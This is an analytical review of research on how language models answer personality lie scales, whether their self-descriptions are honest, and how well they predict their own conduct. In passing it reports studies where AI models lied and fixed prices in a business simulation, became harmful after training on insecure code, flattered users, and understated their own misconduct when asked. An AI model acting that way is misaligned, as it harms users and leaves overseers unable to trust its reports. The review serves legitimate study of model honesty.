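If a model were only answering truthfully, it would deny the faults but not claim virtues that require a body or a past, such as washing before meals or obeying at once as a child. To average 18 in PsychoBench, GPT-4 had to claim at least three virtues as well, though these may have been ones that could be true of software, such as keeping promises. It is also trivially true that something that never eats always washes before meals, but it is equally true that it never does, so a researcher could ask both questions and see whether the model says "yes" to both.

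The argument from truth is weaker for items about present habits. A chatbot can boast, say something nasty or blame the user for its own mistake, all in text. For such items *c* is above zero, and a model that denies everything has *d* = 1, which reduces the formula to

share of denials that are false = *c* / (*c* + 1 − *c*) = *c*.

If every model denies boasting, whether or not it boasts, the denial adds no information. When 30% of models boast, 30% of the denials are false, so a model that denies boasting is still 30% likely to boast, the same as before we asked.

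Models that work as agents, carrying out tasks over many steps, have more conduct to report. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) mentions a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6 ran a business and, trying to maximise profits, fixed prices with other sellers and lied to cut its costs. A model that had done this outside a simulation could not truthfully say it had never taken advantage of anyone.

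It is less clear whose conduct the word "ever" covers. A model usually starts a conversation without memory of the others, and many copies run at once. Suppose it blames someone else for its own mistake in one conversation out of 10,000. The chance that it has done so at least once in *n* conversations is 1 − 0.9999^*n*, which is 0.01% for a single conversation, 63% for 10,000 and practically 100% for a million. The question therefore needs to specify whether it covers only the present conversation, for which "no" is almost certainly true, or all of the model's conversations, for which it is almost certainly false.

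Literal truth also cannot explain the denials when the model answers as a human. When GPT-4o simulated Spanish students, its lie scores were near the maximum, although students have every opportunity to be late or to take things. Something else must have produced those scores, and it may also contribute when the model answers as itself.

Models sometimes speak as if they were human without being asked to. Marks and colleagues quote Claude Sonnet 4.5 writing about "our ancestors" and "our bodies", and describe a Claude model that ran a vending business and told a customer it was wearing a navy blue blazer. So we can't assume that a model forced to answer with a 0 or a 1 is answering as software.

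### A character with good manners

Alignment training might produce high lie-scale scores by teaching the model an assistant persona that behaves well and describes itself that way. If so, the trained model should score higher than the pretrained (base) model. It should also claim virtues as well as deny faults, and its answers should change little with the audience.

*Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* introduced TRAIT, the scenario-based test that Popa and colleagues later used to study faking. TRAIT's developers started with 71 items from two human questionnaires and used GPT-4 to expand them into 1,600 descriptions of behaviour, then into 8,000 everyday situations. Two psychology professionals judged whether sample answers showed a high or low level of the trait, and agreed with the intended key 97.5% of the time.

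The researchers compared five aligned models with four pretrained ones. They also followed Llama 2 7B through the two stages of training that turned it into Tulu 2. In instruction tuning, a model learns to imitate sample answers. In preference tuning, it learns from pairs of answers in which people or another model have marked the one they prefer. Scores run from 0 to 100.

| Trait | Pretrained models | Aligned models | Change in Llama 2 7B after instruction tuning | Further change after preference tuning |
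|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 66.7 | 78.3 | +22.9 | +0.6 |
| Conscientiousness | 81.7 | 91.0 | +10.4 | −0.8 |
| Extraversion | 46.9 | 32.8 | −22.9 | +1.6 |
| Openness | 67.8 | 56.3 | −8.2 | −0.1 |
| Dark traits (average of three) | 27.0 | 9.3 | −41.0 | −0.2 |

The comparison between groups is weaker evidence than the Llama 2 figures, because the aligned group includes GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude, whose pretrained versions the researchers did not test. The Llama 2 figures come from one model before and after training, and they differ in the same direction as the groups do.

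These changes resemble good manners more than a general wish to look good. When Salecha and colleagues put more questions in each prompt, GPT-4 scored higher on extraversion and openness as well as agreeableness. In the TRAIT comparison, alignment training lowered extraversion and openness, which suggests a considerate, reserved assistant. The two studies used different models and kinds of question, but training and test recognition may well have separate effects.

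The training data partly explain the result. For seven of the eight traits in TRAIT, the score moved in the direction that was more common in the instruction data. The sizes of the changes match the data less well, since openness changed least even though the instruction data were by far the most lopsided on it. The preference data were nearly balanced on every trait, which may be why preference tuning changed so little.

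In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) used self-report questionnaires to compare six base models with their instruction-tuned versions, collecting 27 answers to each item from every model. The tuned models described themselves as more open, more agreeable and less neurotic, with no significant difference in extraversion or conscientiousness. Openness rose in these self-reports but fell on TRAIT's scenarios, so the two methods do not measure the same change.

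Han, Kocielnik and colleagues describe the tuned models as about 1.5 standard deviations higher in openness, but that figure is a logistic regression coefficient, not the difference between the two groups' averages. With the other traits held constant, each extra standard deviation of openness multiplied the odds that a set of answers came from a tuned model by 4.4 (e^1.48). A firmer finding is that tuned models' answers varied less on five of the six traits measured, as one would expect if training had settled the model on one character.

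Neither study used a lie scale. The closest available evidence is the MMPI-2 results of Vasiliuk and colleagues, in which the instruction-tuned model had the higher L score in six of nine pairs. If training had no effect and each pair were a coin toss, the instruction-tuned model would score higher in six or more pairs 25% of the time. The result is therefore weak evidence, and a growing habit of answering "false" could also explain it.

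A well-mannered character should also be hard to remove with a prompt. In TRAIT, the researchers told four aligned models to show a high or low level of each trait and scored how often they picked matching answers. The models scored 91.1 when told to be low in psychopathy but only 79.8 when told to be high. The researchers suspect that alignment training suppresses harmful answers. But the models were even worse at showing high neuroticism (72.3), which is not particularly harmful, and did well at showing high Machiavellianism (87.3) and narcissism (85.4). This pattern fits a character that is calm as well as kind. Without pretrained models for comparison, we can't tell how much of the resistance came from alignment training.

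In PsychoBench, weakening the effect of GPT-4's safety training barely changed its lie score, which is evidence against a simple link between safety training and lie scores. A model might keep its good manners even when it no longer resists giving harmful answers, or the lie score might have another cause.

### How training could reward a flattering self-description

A slight preference among the people who compare answers can have a large effect. Suppose they see two replies to a question about keeping promises, one claiming perfect reliability and one admitting to lapses, and prefer the perfect one 60% of the time. Preference training commonly assumes that

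probability of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*A − *r*B)),

where *r*A and *r*B are the rewards for the two answers. A preference of 60% implies a difference in reward of ln(0.6 / 0.4), or 0.41.

Training then raises the reward while a penalty keeps the model close to where it started. If *β* is the strength of the penalty, the best possible result multiplies the original odds of giving answer A by

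e^((*r*A − *r*B) / *β*) = 1.5^(1/*β*).

With *β* = 0.1, a common setting, the odds rise by a factor of 58. A model that began by giving each answer half the time would end up claiming perfect reliability 98% of the time, even though four in ten raters preferred the admission. With *β* = 1, it would do so only 60% of the time. Real training does not reach this optimum exactly, and the assumed 60% rater preference is invented. Raters' actual preferences on lie-scale questions appear not to have been measured.

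A model may learn to deny ordinary faults even if developers never train it on questions about character. Marks and colleagues propose that a model learns from each training example what sort of character would give that answer, and becomes more like that character elsewhere. Their main evidence is that models trained to slip security flaws into code also expressed a wish to harm people, though the training examples contained nothing about harming people. This did not happen when the user's prompt explicitly asked for insecure code, because the model was then just following instructions. By the same reasoning, training on thousands of patient, careful replies about spreadsheets could make a model more like a character who would deny cheating at cards. A researcher could test this by giving a base model the lie scale before and after training it only on polite replies to practical requests.

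### What developers ask for

Developers now publish descriptions of the character they want their models to have, and some passages cover how a model should describe itself. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, is central to training the company's models. Anthropic wants Claude to be a "genuinely good, wise, and virtuous agent", an aim that would tend to raise a lie score. It also asks Claude to be more honest than many people expect of one another, and to avoid even white lies. Claude should try to predict its own behaviour accurately when asked, and should take ownership of its mistakes, some of which may be serious.

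A model that met all these aims would not claim that all its habits are good. It would admit that it sometimes gets things wrong, and it would deny taking a pin, perhaps explaining that it has no hands. Anthropic's honesty rules also cover sincere statements but not role-play, so a model that answered falsely while playing a nineteen-year-old student at a researcher's request would not break them. A lie score from such a role therefore can't show whether the model meets Anthropic's standard.

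OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) gives comparable guidance. If asked which of two presidents it prefers, the assistant should reply that it has no personal political beliefs, which is close to answering "does not apply". If asked whether it is conscious, it should express uncertainty, and the Model Spec lists both a flat "no" and a flat "yes" as violations. A questionnaire that accepts only 0 or 1 doesn't allow these replies.

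Both documents describe aims, which a model may fail to meet. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour may depart from its constitution, and *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests of how well OpenAI's models follow the Spec. The documents are also newer than the models with published lie scores, so they can't explain GPT-4's 18.0. But if this training works, current models' scores should fall when the format allows an explanation.

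Marks and colleagues suggest that training a model to tell small untruths may make it more willing to lie in general. For example, a model told to keep its system prompt (the developer's background instructions) secret might be trained to say that it doesn't know of any prompt, when it could say that it can't reveal it. Rewarding a false claim of perfect habits might have the same effect.

### Answers learned from text

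Questionnaires, scoring keys and advice for job applicants are available online, and a model may have learned from them which answers usually follow such questions. If so, base models should already score high, and scores should be higher on well-known questionnaires than on new items with the same meaning.

The men in the 1985 norm averaged 7.1 on the Eysenck lie scale, so a model that copied ordinary people's answers would also average about 7. To reach 18, a model would have to draw on unusually favourable text, such as interview advice or descriptions of admirable characters.

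Models know a lot about popular questionnaires. Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, tested 21 models on four of them, covering personality, values, moral views and dark traits. When the researchers hid the most informative word of an item, the models supplied it 39% of the time on average, and GPT-5 did so 79% of the time. They were worse at recalling whole items. When asked to write out an item from its number, the models produced text that was on average no more similar to the real wording than a plain definition of the trait was (0.31 against 0.32).

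The models matched items to their traits almost perfectly, but this is weak evidence of memorisation because anyone who understands English can guess that an item about being talkative measures extraversion. When told to produce a given score on an item, the models missed by an average of 0.45 points on a five-point scale, and GPT-5 missed by 0.10. Random answers would miss by 1.73. This shows that the models can use a scoring rule when told to, but not whether they do so otherwise.

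Han, Song and colleagues found stronger signs of memorisation for the two most popular questionnaires, so their figures may not carry over to the Eysenck questionnaire, which is older and less popular and which they did not test. Salecha and colleagues found that rewording the items left GPT-4's shift about the same, which is evidence against word-for-word recall. A model could still have learned the general rule that people describe themselves favourably when an item sounds like part of a personality test, and that rule would apply to reworded items too.

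Learned text and a trained character can both explain the denial, because the character may build on patterns the model learned from text. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for the internal patterns behind four traits in OLMo-3 7B, an open model whose developers released copies saved throughout training. They found usable patterns within the first 0.22% of pretraining. Adding these early patterns to the finished assistant's internal activity still changed its behaviour in the expected direction. Later training seems to have strengthened or weakened some traits rather than created them.

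The impoliteness pattern had less effect after instruction tuning, where the sample answers were polite. The patterns for evil and sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless of the facts) weakened only at preference tuning. In Tulu 2, by contrast, nearly all of the drop in dark-trait scores came at instruction tuning. But the two measurements differ, since TRAIT records which answers a model picks, while Moskvoretskii and colleagues recorded how far an added pattern could push it. Tulu 2's dark-trait scores had also fallen by about four-fifths before preference tuning, which left little to remove. Which stage matters probably depends on the data a developer uses at each one.

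### Answers chosen to influence an evaluator

If a model answers to influence someone, its score should depend on how the result will be used. The score should fall when the model has good reason to think that nobody will use the answers, rise when a good impression brings an advantage, and fall when a bad impression does. Popa and colleagues and Salecha and colleagues found shifts that show models respond to the setting, but neither experiment gave good evidence of a motive.

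Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, gave nine models the same questionnaire with instructions to answer honestly and with instructions to fake good. On ordinary rating scales, the difference between the two sets of answers was consistently large. This shows that models can make a better impression when told to, but like other instructed faking, it doesn't show a motive to do so.

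If there is a motive, it could belong to the assistant character, which might want to appear good as a person would. It could also belong to the underlying model, which might play a pleasant assistant for reasons of its own. Marks and colleagues discuss both possibilities and leave open how much of a model's behaviour the character explains. A lie score can't distinguish between them, since both would produce the same denials. Of the four explanations, influence has the least direct evidence, though few experiments have given models a real stake in the result.

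### Tests that could separate the explanations

The table gives what each explanation predicts for five tests.

| Test | The denials are true | Training taught good manners | The model repeats learned text | The model answers to influence an evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for a reason for each answer | Facts about being software | Appeals to values such as honesty | Stock phrases, or reasons from a human life | Whatever reason sounds best |
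| Offer "does not apply" | It replaces the denials of human-only faults | It does so there, but claims of good habits remain | Little use of it, since the published tests allow only yes or no | It appears where it looks better than an admission |
| Use new items about a chatbot's own work | Real faults are admitted | Faults are denied or gracefully admitted, depending on the training | Answers are less favourable than on famous items | Faults are denied, especially when the result matters |
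| Test copies saved during training | Denials become consistent once the model answers as an AI | Scores rise during alignment training | Scores are already high after pretraining | Private and public answers diverge as the model learns to recognise tests |
| Measure internal activity | No link with deception | Patterns for the assistant character drive the answers | Patterns for questionnaire text drive the answers | Patterns for deception or evaluation drive the answers |

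Asking a model for its reasons is the easiest test but the least reliable, because a model's account of its own answers may not describe what produced them. Marks and colleagues report an example in which Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked whether 3 + 5 = 8. The model concluded in its written reasoning that the sum was correct, then began its answer with "No". They attribute this to a strong bias towards "no" on simple yes/no questions about arithmetic. If such a bias extends to lie items, it would add points on 15 of the 21 in the Eysenck scale.

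A model's confession is no more reliable than its denial. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about hiding a secret goal, the model went on to write that its goal was to make paperclips. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that training gave the model this goal, which is a stock example in stories about dangerous AI. A model that admits to answering in order to impress might likewise be continuing the text in a familiar way.

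The "does not apply" option is easy to add, and a researcher should combine it with items sorted in advance by whether they can be true of a chatbot. No published study appears to have done this with the full Eysenck scale. Malberg and colleagues came close by dropping the Marlowe-Crowne statements that do not suit language models, but they measured how an audience changed the answers, not how much virtue the models claimed overall.

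To test whether a model denies faults because it has memorised published questionnaires, a researcher could write new items whose true answers are known. For example, the items could ask whether the model has ever cited a source without checking it or reported an unfinished task as finished, and the researcher could test models whose logs show that they have. The researcher should pair each new item with a published one that is about equally embarrassing, so that any difference in the answers reflects familiarity rather than the seriousness of the fault. TRAIT's 8,000 situations were new when its developers wrote them, and aligned models still chose the well-behaved answers, which suggests that memorisation is not the whole explanation. But this result may not apply to lie scales, which ask what the respondent has done rather than what to do in a situation.

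Tests at different stages of training have covered general personality traits, dark traits and the four patterns in OLMo-3. For lie scales, the only such data are the before-and-after pairs from Vasiliuk and colleagues. Testing the copies of OLMo-3 saved during training would show more detail if the researcher reported claimed virtues and denied faults separately. A base model often continues a questionnaire instead of following its instructions, so comparing the probabilities it gives to "yes" and "no" would work better than waiting for a usable reply.

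Internal measurements could provide the strongest evidence, because researchers can change the activity and see whether the answers change with it. The usual method finds a direction in the numbers that represent the model's state as it writes. Moskvoretskii and colleagues had the model write passages that showed a trait and passages that showed its opposite, discarded the failures, and subtracted the average activity of one group from that of the other:

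*v* = mean activity with the trait − mean activity with its opposite.

Adding a multiple of *v* while the model writes strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes such patterns as controlling a model's character traits.

For a lie scale, a researcher could build one direction from deceptive and honest statements and another from assistant-like and other characters. If weakening deception lowered the score without changing the answers to control questions, that would support the idea that the model answers in order to influence an evaluator. If moving away from the assistant character lowered the score, good manners would be the better explanation. Marks and colleagues describe an "Assistant Axis" that could be used in the second experiment, but pushing a model far along it can make the model stop identifying as an AI. The researcher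 would therefore have to check whether the model had become franker or had started answering as a human character with ordinary faults, such as having been late for work.

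## Checking a model's self-description against what it does

Even a full explanation of why a model denies a fault would not show whether the model has that fault. Calling a chatbot hypocritical, as Huang and colleagues tentatively did, also requires evidence of how it behaves.

### What hypocrisy requires

A hypocrite professes a moral standard or claims a virtue, and then acts against it. On some accounts, he must also be trying to appear better than he is. A man who tells his children never to gamble but spends his evenings at the casino is a hypocrite on either account if he hides the habit. If he admits it and is trying to stop, most people would call him weak instead, although his words and conduct conflict just as much.

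Philosophers disagree about what turns such a conflict into hypocrisy. *Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?* (Nunes, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) summarises two accounts. Roger Crisp and Christopher Cowton argued in 1994 that all forms of hypocrisy involve a lack of moral seriousness, meaning that the hypocrite has no real commitment to the values he professes. Eva Kittay described hypocrisy in 1982 as a special kind of deception, in which people mislead others about their own beliefs. Crisp and Cowton's account, unlike Kittay's, does not require an attempt to deceive.

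In the 1990s, Daniel Batson and colleagues showed how to detect hypocrisy in the laboratory. They asked participants to assign one of two tasks to themselves and the other to a stranger. One task offered a chance to win a prize and the other was dull. Participants could toss a coin in private, which most people considered a fair way to decide. In one experiment with 20 participants, ten tossed the coin, and nine of those ten gave themselves the better task. If all ten had followed the coin, the chance of nine or more getting the better task would have been about 1%, so some must have ignored the result and taken the task they wanted.

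Batson could not tell which of the nine had cheated. About five of the ten would have won an honest toss, so perhaps four of the nine were hypocrites and the other five were lucky. His evidence was still much better than a questionnaire's, because he knew how often honest tossing should produce each outcome.

In 2017 Jillian Jordan and colleagues proposed that people dislike hypocrites so much because condemning a bad act signals that the speaker does not commit it, and the hypocrite's signal is false. In their experiments, condemning an act did more to convince people that the speaker was good than directly claiming to behave well did. Participants also judged hypocrites more harshly than people who lied directly about their conduct. But they did not think badly of "honest hypocrites", who condemned an act and admitted to doing it themselves. On this account, people object to the false impression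 hypocrites give rather than to their inconsistency.

A lie scale records only claims. A respondent who answers "yes" to item 86 claims that she always practises what she preaches, but the psychologist has no record of what she preaches or what she practises. Most items also don't reveal the respondent's moral standards, since a person can deny ever having cheated at a game without thinking that cheating is wrong. A lie-scale score alone therefore can't establish that a person or a model is a hypocrite. A researcher would also need a measure of conduct and, on Kittay's account, evidence of an attempt to deceive.

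### Personality scores and conduct in 12 models

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han and colleagues compared questionnaire answers with behavior in 12 instruction-tuned models. Six were small, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and the six large ones were Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.1 405B, Qwen2.5 72B, Qwen3 235B, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Each model completed the Big Five Inventory and the Self-Regulation Questionnaire, which covers self-control and pursuing goals. Each then did four tasks, which gave five measures of behavior because the honesty task produced two.

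| Task | What the model did | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| Card game | Chose how many of 32 cards to turn over, gaining from good cards and losing from bad ones | Risk-taking |
| Word association | Matched names from two social groups with good and bad words | Stereotyping |
| Factual questions, half with invented names | Answered and stated its confidence | Honesty about what it knows (confidence against accuracy) |
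| The same questions | Reviewed its answers and stated its confidence again | Consistency of its confidence |
| Moral dilemmas | Answered alone, then again after a user disagreed | Sycophancy |

Han and colleagues used research on people to predict how each trait should relate to each measure. For example, people with better self-regulation take fewer risks, and agreeable people conform more. The researchers gave each model the questionnaires and tasks 27 times, with three repetitions for each combination of three system prompts and three temperatures.

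About 24% of the links between traits and behavior were statistically significant, well above the 5% expected by chance. But only 52% of those significant links ran in the same direction as in people, close to the 50% expected by chance. A model's rating of its own agreeableness therefore barely helped predict whether it would be more or less sycophantic.

When Han and colleagues counted all the links for each model, significant or not, the small Llama and Qwen models matched the human direction 43% to 50% of the time. Some large models did better, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 64%, GPT-4o at 68% and Qwen3 235B at 82%, but only Qwen3's result was clearly above chance. If none of the 12 models had any real link, at least one would still beat chance at this level of confidence about 26% of the time (1 − 0.975^12). Pure luck is less likely because all three models scored higher, and larger models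 may well describe themselves somewhat more accurately.

The general failure is less surprising given the method. Han and colleagues fitted a separate statistical model for each language model and task, so they were mostly comparing repeated runs of one model. As in PsychoBench, these runs are not separate respondents. If a model has one fixed level of agreeableness, its questionnaire scores will differ between runs only because of the prompt and chance, so there is no reason to expect those differences to predict its conduct in another conversation. The analyses that pooled several models also found only scattered links between questionnaire scores and conduct, which is better evidence that the questionnaires predict little.

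Han and colleagues ran a cleaner test by using persona prompts to change the models' self-descriptions, then checking whether their behavior changed too. The prompts, written in three styles, told the models to be agreeable or self-regulated. For each measure, the next table shows the multiplier on the odds that a model had received the persona prompt when its score was one standard deviation higher. A multiplier of 1 means the score doesn't help predict whether the model received the prompt.

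| Persona | Measure | Multiplier of the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeable | Self-rated agreeableness | 37 to 81 |
| Agreeable | Sycophancy | 0.95 to 1.4 |
| Self-regulated | Self-rated self-regulation | 9 to 18 |
| Self-regulated | Risk-taking | 0.87 to 1.2 |

The persona showed almost at once in the questionnaire answers but barely in the model's behavior. One style of prompt produced a small but significant increase in sycophancy. The two kinds of multiplier are not strictly comparable, because the self-report figures hold the other traits constant and the behavioral figures could not, but the contrast is too large for this difference to explain.

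These results are a reason not to use a questionnaire score to predict a model's behavior, but they are not evidence of hypocrisy. A model that rates itself as agreeable and then keeps its opinion on a moral dilemma has not broken any standard it claimed to hold. None of the tasks tested a claim from a lie scale, such as never blaming others for one's mistakes. People's desirability scores also hardly predicted their generosity in the economic games that Lanz and colleagues reviewed.

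### Moral values, judgments and reasons

Nunes and colleagues tested models directly for hypocrisy, which they defined as a conflict between the values someone endorses in the abstract and their judgments of concrete cases involving those values. By this definition, someone is a hypocrite if they say that fairness matters greatly but see nothing wrong with a runner taking a short cut to win a marathon. They admit that they largely stipulated this definition and that "deception" is probably the wrong word for contradictions in a model's output.

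The researchers gave GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 two questionnaires. In the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, respondents rate how much general considerations, such as fairness, loyalty and purity, matter to their judgments of right and wrong. In the Moral Foundations Vignettes, they rate how wrong each of 68 specific violations is. Each model answered both questionnaires in a single conversation, 100 times in each order. The researchers excluded Gemini Pro and Llama 2 because these models could not keep to the answer format.

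Within each questionnaire, the models were about as consistent as people, apart from Claude on the abstract questions. But their answers to one questionnaire barely predicted their answers to the other. In people, abstract values explained 17% to 38% of the variation in concrete judgments, and each value predicted judgments of the matching kind of violation. In the models, abstract values explained less than 8% in most cases and about 10% at most. For GPT-4, only loyalty predicted judgments of the matching kind of violation. Claude's purity scores predicted its judgments of every kind of violation, including unfairness and disloyalty.

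Nunes and colleagues concluded that both models behaved as hypocrites, but their statistics do not support that. They treated each run as a separate participant. If a model rates fairness at 5 and condemns cheating in every run, its values and judgments agree perfectly, but the analysis finds no link between them because neither varies. With a little random noise in both sets of answers, the result would look like GPT-4's. Finding a contradiction would require comparing the levels of the answers, for example by looking for runs that rate fairness as very important and cheating as harmless.

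The vignettes also ask what the model thinks of other people's conduct, so the study compares one set of the model's stated opinions with another. By the same test, Clifford and colleagues' human participants were not hypocrites, because their judgments followed their stated values. But people with coherent moral opinions can still be hypocrites in the ordinary sense. Batson's participants also agreed about what was fair, and some of them cheated with the coin.

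In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) compared the reasons models give with the choices they make. They put six moral dilemmas to 13 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, and collected more than 600 answers. In one dilemma, a man must decide whether to steal a drug that could save his wife. Other language models then sorted the reasons into the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from fear of punishment at stage 1 to universal principles at stage 6.

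The two highest stages accounted for 86% of the models' answers, compared with roughly 20% of people's. About half of people's answers were at stage 4, which stresses rules and social order, while 10% of the models' were. Asking the models to reason step by step or to answer as a moral philosopher made no significant difference. Kasat and colleagues call this moral ventriloquism, meaning that alignment training teaches a model to sound like a mature moral thinker without the reasoning behind it.

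Their evidence on choices is less damning than the name suggests, because reasons and choices were strongly associated overall, at 0.61 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). The mismatches were concentrated in some models, most visibly GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, which gave high-stage reasons for choices the researchers classed as lower-stage. Reasons and choices matched best in DeepSeek R1 and the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B.

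Classifying the choices by stage is the weak step, because Kohlberg assigned stages to people's reasons. In his scheme, a person at any stage could defend either stealing the drug or not stealing it, so a "low-stage choice" with a "high-stage reason" may be coherent. Kasat and colleagues also acknowledge that the highest stages resemble what alignment training rewards, and that their judges had been through such training. The choices were hypothetical, so even a real mismatch would only show that a model argues badly for what it says it would do. The study does show that high-minded moral language is the default for almost any current assistant, so it is little help in telling one assistant from another.

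### What models know about their own tendencies

A false claim made in good faith is not hypocrisy, so it matters whether models know anything about their own tendencies. Some experiments suggest that they do.

The best-known result comes from *Tell me about yourself* (2025), in which Jan Betley and colleagues trained models on examples of a particular behaviour, such as choosing the riskier of two lotteries, without describing the behaviour in words. When later asked about its attitude to such choices, one of these models answered "risk-seeking". *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes this experiment and a related one by Plunkett and colleagues, who trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to make decisions that gave randomly chosen weights to different considerations. The models could report the weights fairly accurately, and further training improved their reports.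 Since the weights were random, the models could not have guessed them from general knowledge about AI.

Models' ability to report their own learned behavior is patchy. *Introspection Adapters* (2026), which trains models to report what they have learned, describes this ability as unreliable without that training. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) produced it with a very small change to a model's weights, but found that it was specific to one subject area and relied on separate internal patterns for different tasks. A model that can report a preference for risky lotteries may therefore be unable to report that it blames others for its mistakes.

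The follow-up closest to a lie scale asked models how harmful they were. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions or on insecure code, either of which can make a model harmful in unrelated conversations. They then retrained the same models on correct answers or secure code. At each stage, they measured how harmful the models' replies were and had the models rate themselves on six contrasts, such as honest or dishonest. Both scores run from 0 (harmless) to 1.

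| Stage of training | Measured harmfulness | Self-rated harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Original models | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| After wrong trivia answers | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| After correct trivia answers | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| After insecure code | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| After secure code | 0.24 | 0.23 |

The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.79 across all 15 models. Models that had become harmful described themselves as harmful, which is inconsistent with socially desirable responding. Vaugrante and colleagues conclude that asking a model about itself can give useful information about its safety.

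But the models' self-ratings recovered faster than their behavior. After retraining on correct trivia answers, the models were slightly more harmful than those trained on insecure code (0.43 against 0.39) but rated themselves far less harmful (0.14 against 0.36). Most of this gap came from the two smaller model sizes, which kept giving harmful replies while describing themselves as nearly harmless. Anyone relying on the self-ratings would have concluded too early that the models were repaired. The harmfulness scores and self-ratings are not directly comparable, because the harmfulness score used only the worst of ten replies to each prompt. If a model gives a harmful reply 10% of the time, the worst of ten will be harmful about 65% of the time.

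A high correlation is also easier to get when the models differ widely, and these 15 ranged from ordinary assistants to ones that incited violence. Readers of a lie score usually want to compare ordinary assistants, and a questionnaire that separates the extremes might be useless for that. All three original models denied having any harmful intentions.

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) reports the largest test of self-knowledge in ordinary models. It covers nine evaluations, including tests of sycophancy, lying under pressure and cheating on tasks, and nine models, three of which (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) were run both with and without step-by-step reasoning. Each evaluation had many conditions. For sycophancy, each condition was a school or university subject, and Blandfort and Pawar measured how often a model gave up a correct answer in that subject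 when a user pushed back. They then asked the model to predict its rate for each condition and correlated the predictions with the measured rates.

Blandfort and Pawar's main innovation was a set of controls. A model might predict its own conduct correctly because it knows how AI assistants usually behave, without knowing anything about itself. So they also asked about "capable AI agents in general" and used other models' answers and conduct as predictors.

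| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's conduct |
|---|---|
| Its answer about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Its answer about AI agents in general, from the same description | 0.16 |
| Its answer about itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Its answer about AI agents in general, after seeing the questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, after seeing the questions | 0.35 |
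| Other models' measured conduct | 0.53 |

A model's answers about itself matched its behavior no better than its answers about AI in general. Its answers also matched other models' behavior nearly as well as its own (0.25 against 0.27). More capable models did not give significantly more accurate self-reports, although the results don't rule out a small improvement. Training models on records of their own behavior made their self-reports slightly more accurate, but it also changed their behavior, so the models partly learned to describe how they used to behave.

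Naming the model as the subject had one consistent effect, which was to make its predictions more favorable. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. On a test of ability, where a high rate is good, they predicted higher scores for themselves. This is the socially desirable responding that psychologists look for in people, and here the researchers could compare the predictions with measured behavior. Working from descriptions alone, models understated their measured rates by 19 points on average, and by 42 points on PropensityBench, a test of whether agents misuse dangerous tools under pressure. On that test, models almost uniformly denied misconduct when asked about themselves, but their answers about AI agents in general distinguished riskier situations from less risky ones.

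These figures are much better evidence than a lie-scale score that models describe themselves too favourably, but they do not show that the models hold more accurate information about themselves than they report. Blandfort and Pawar tried a list experiment, a survey method in which the respondent says only how many statements on a list are true, not which ones. It recovered no hidden knowledge where direct questions had failed. They also varied the incentives to answer honestly, but say that this could not fully separate ignorance from strategic misreporting.

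The correlations compare conditions within one model, so they show whether its self-reports identify the conditions in which it misbehaves. They don't show whether models that report more misconduct than others also misbehave more, which matters for interpreting a lie score. Testing that would require comparing levels of reported and actual misconduct across many models.

### A disposition or a way of talking

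A disposition affects what a model does as well as how it describes itself, so if a high lie score reflects a disposition, whatever made the model deny cheating should also make it cheat less. If the score reflects only a trained way of talking, developers could raise or lower it without changing what the model does.

Berg and Lulla (2026), in *Exploitation Without Deception*, showed that a model's self-description can differ from its behavior. They amplified two sets of internal features in Llama 3.3 70B, which are recurring patterns in the model's activity that correspond roughly to concepts. They chose the first set by comparing the model's activity when it answered as a ruthless character with its activity when it answered as a kind one, and the second by searching the features' text labels for words such as "narcissistic". The model then completed a dark-trait questionnaire and rated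 12 everyday situations, such as whether to take credit for a team's work, with both scored from 1 to 5.

| Intervention | Dark-trait questionnaire | Everyday situations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.56 | 1.38 |
| Features found by label | 2.96 | 1.33 |
| Features found by comparing characters | 3.31 | 2.15 |
| Prompt to play a Machiavellian character | 4.66 | 4.83 |

Intervening on the features found by label made the model describe itself as darker but did not change its choices, while intervening on the features found by comparing characters changed both. Both interventions raised the dark-trait score, so they could not have been distinguished by questionnaire scores alone. The experiment covers one model and measures conduct by the model's answers about imagined situations, so it can show a gap between self-description and stated choices, but not between self-description and action.

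This may also explain why the persona prompt had a large effect here but almost none in Han and colleagues' tasks. When a model playing a villain is asked about stealing credit, the answer that fits the role is obvious. It is much less obvious how an agreeable character would react to a stranger's opinion about a moral dilemma, or how a self-regulated one would play a card game.

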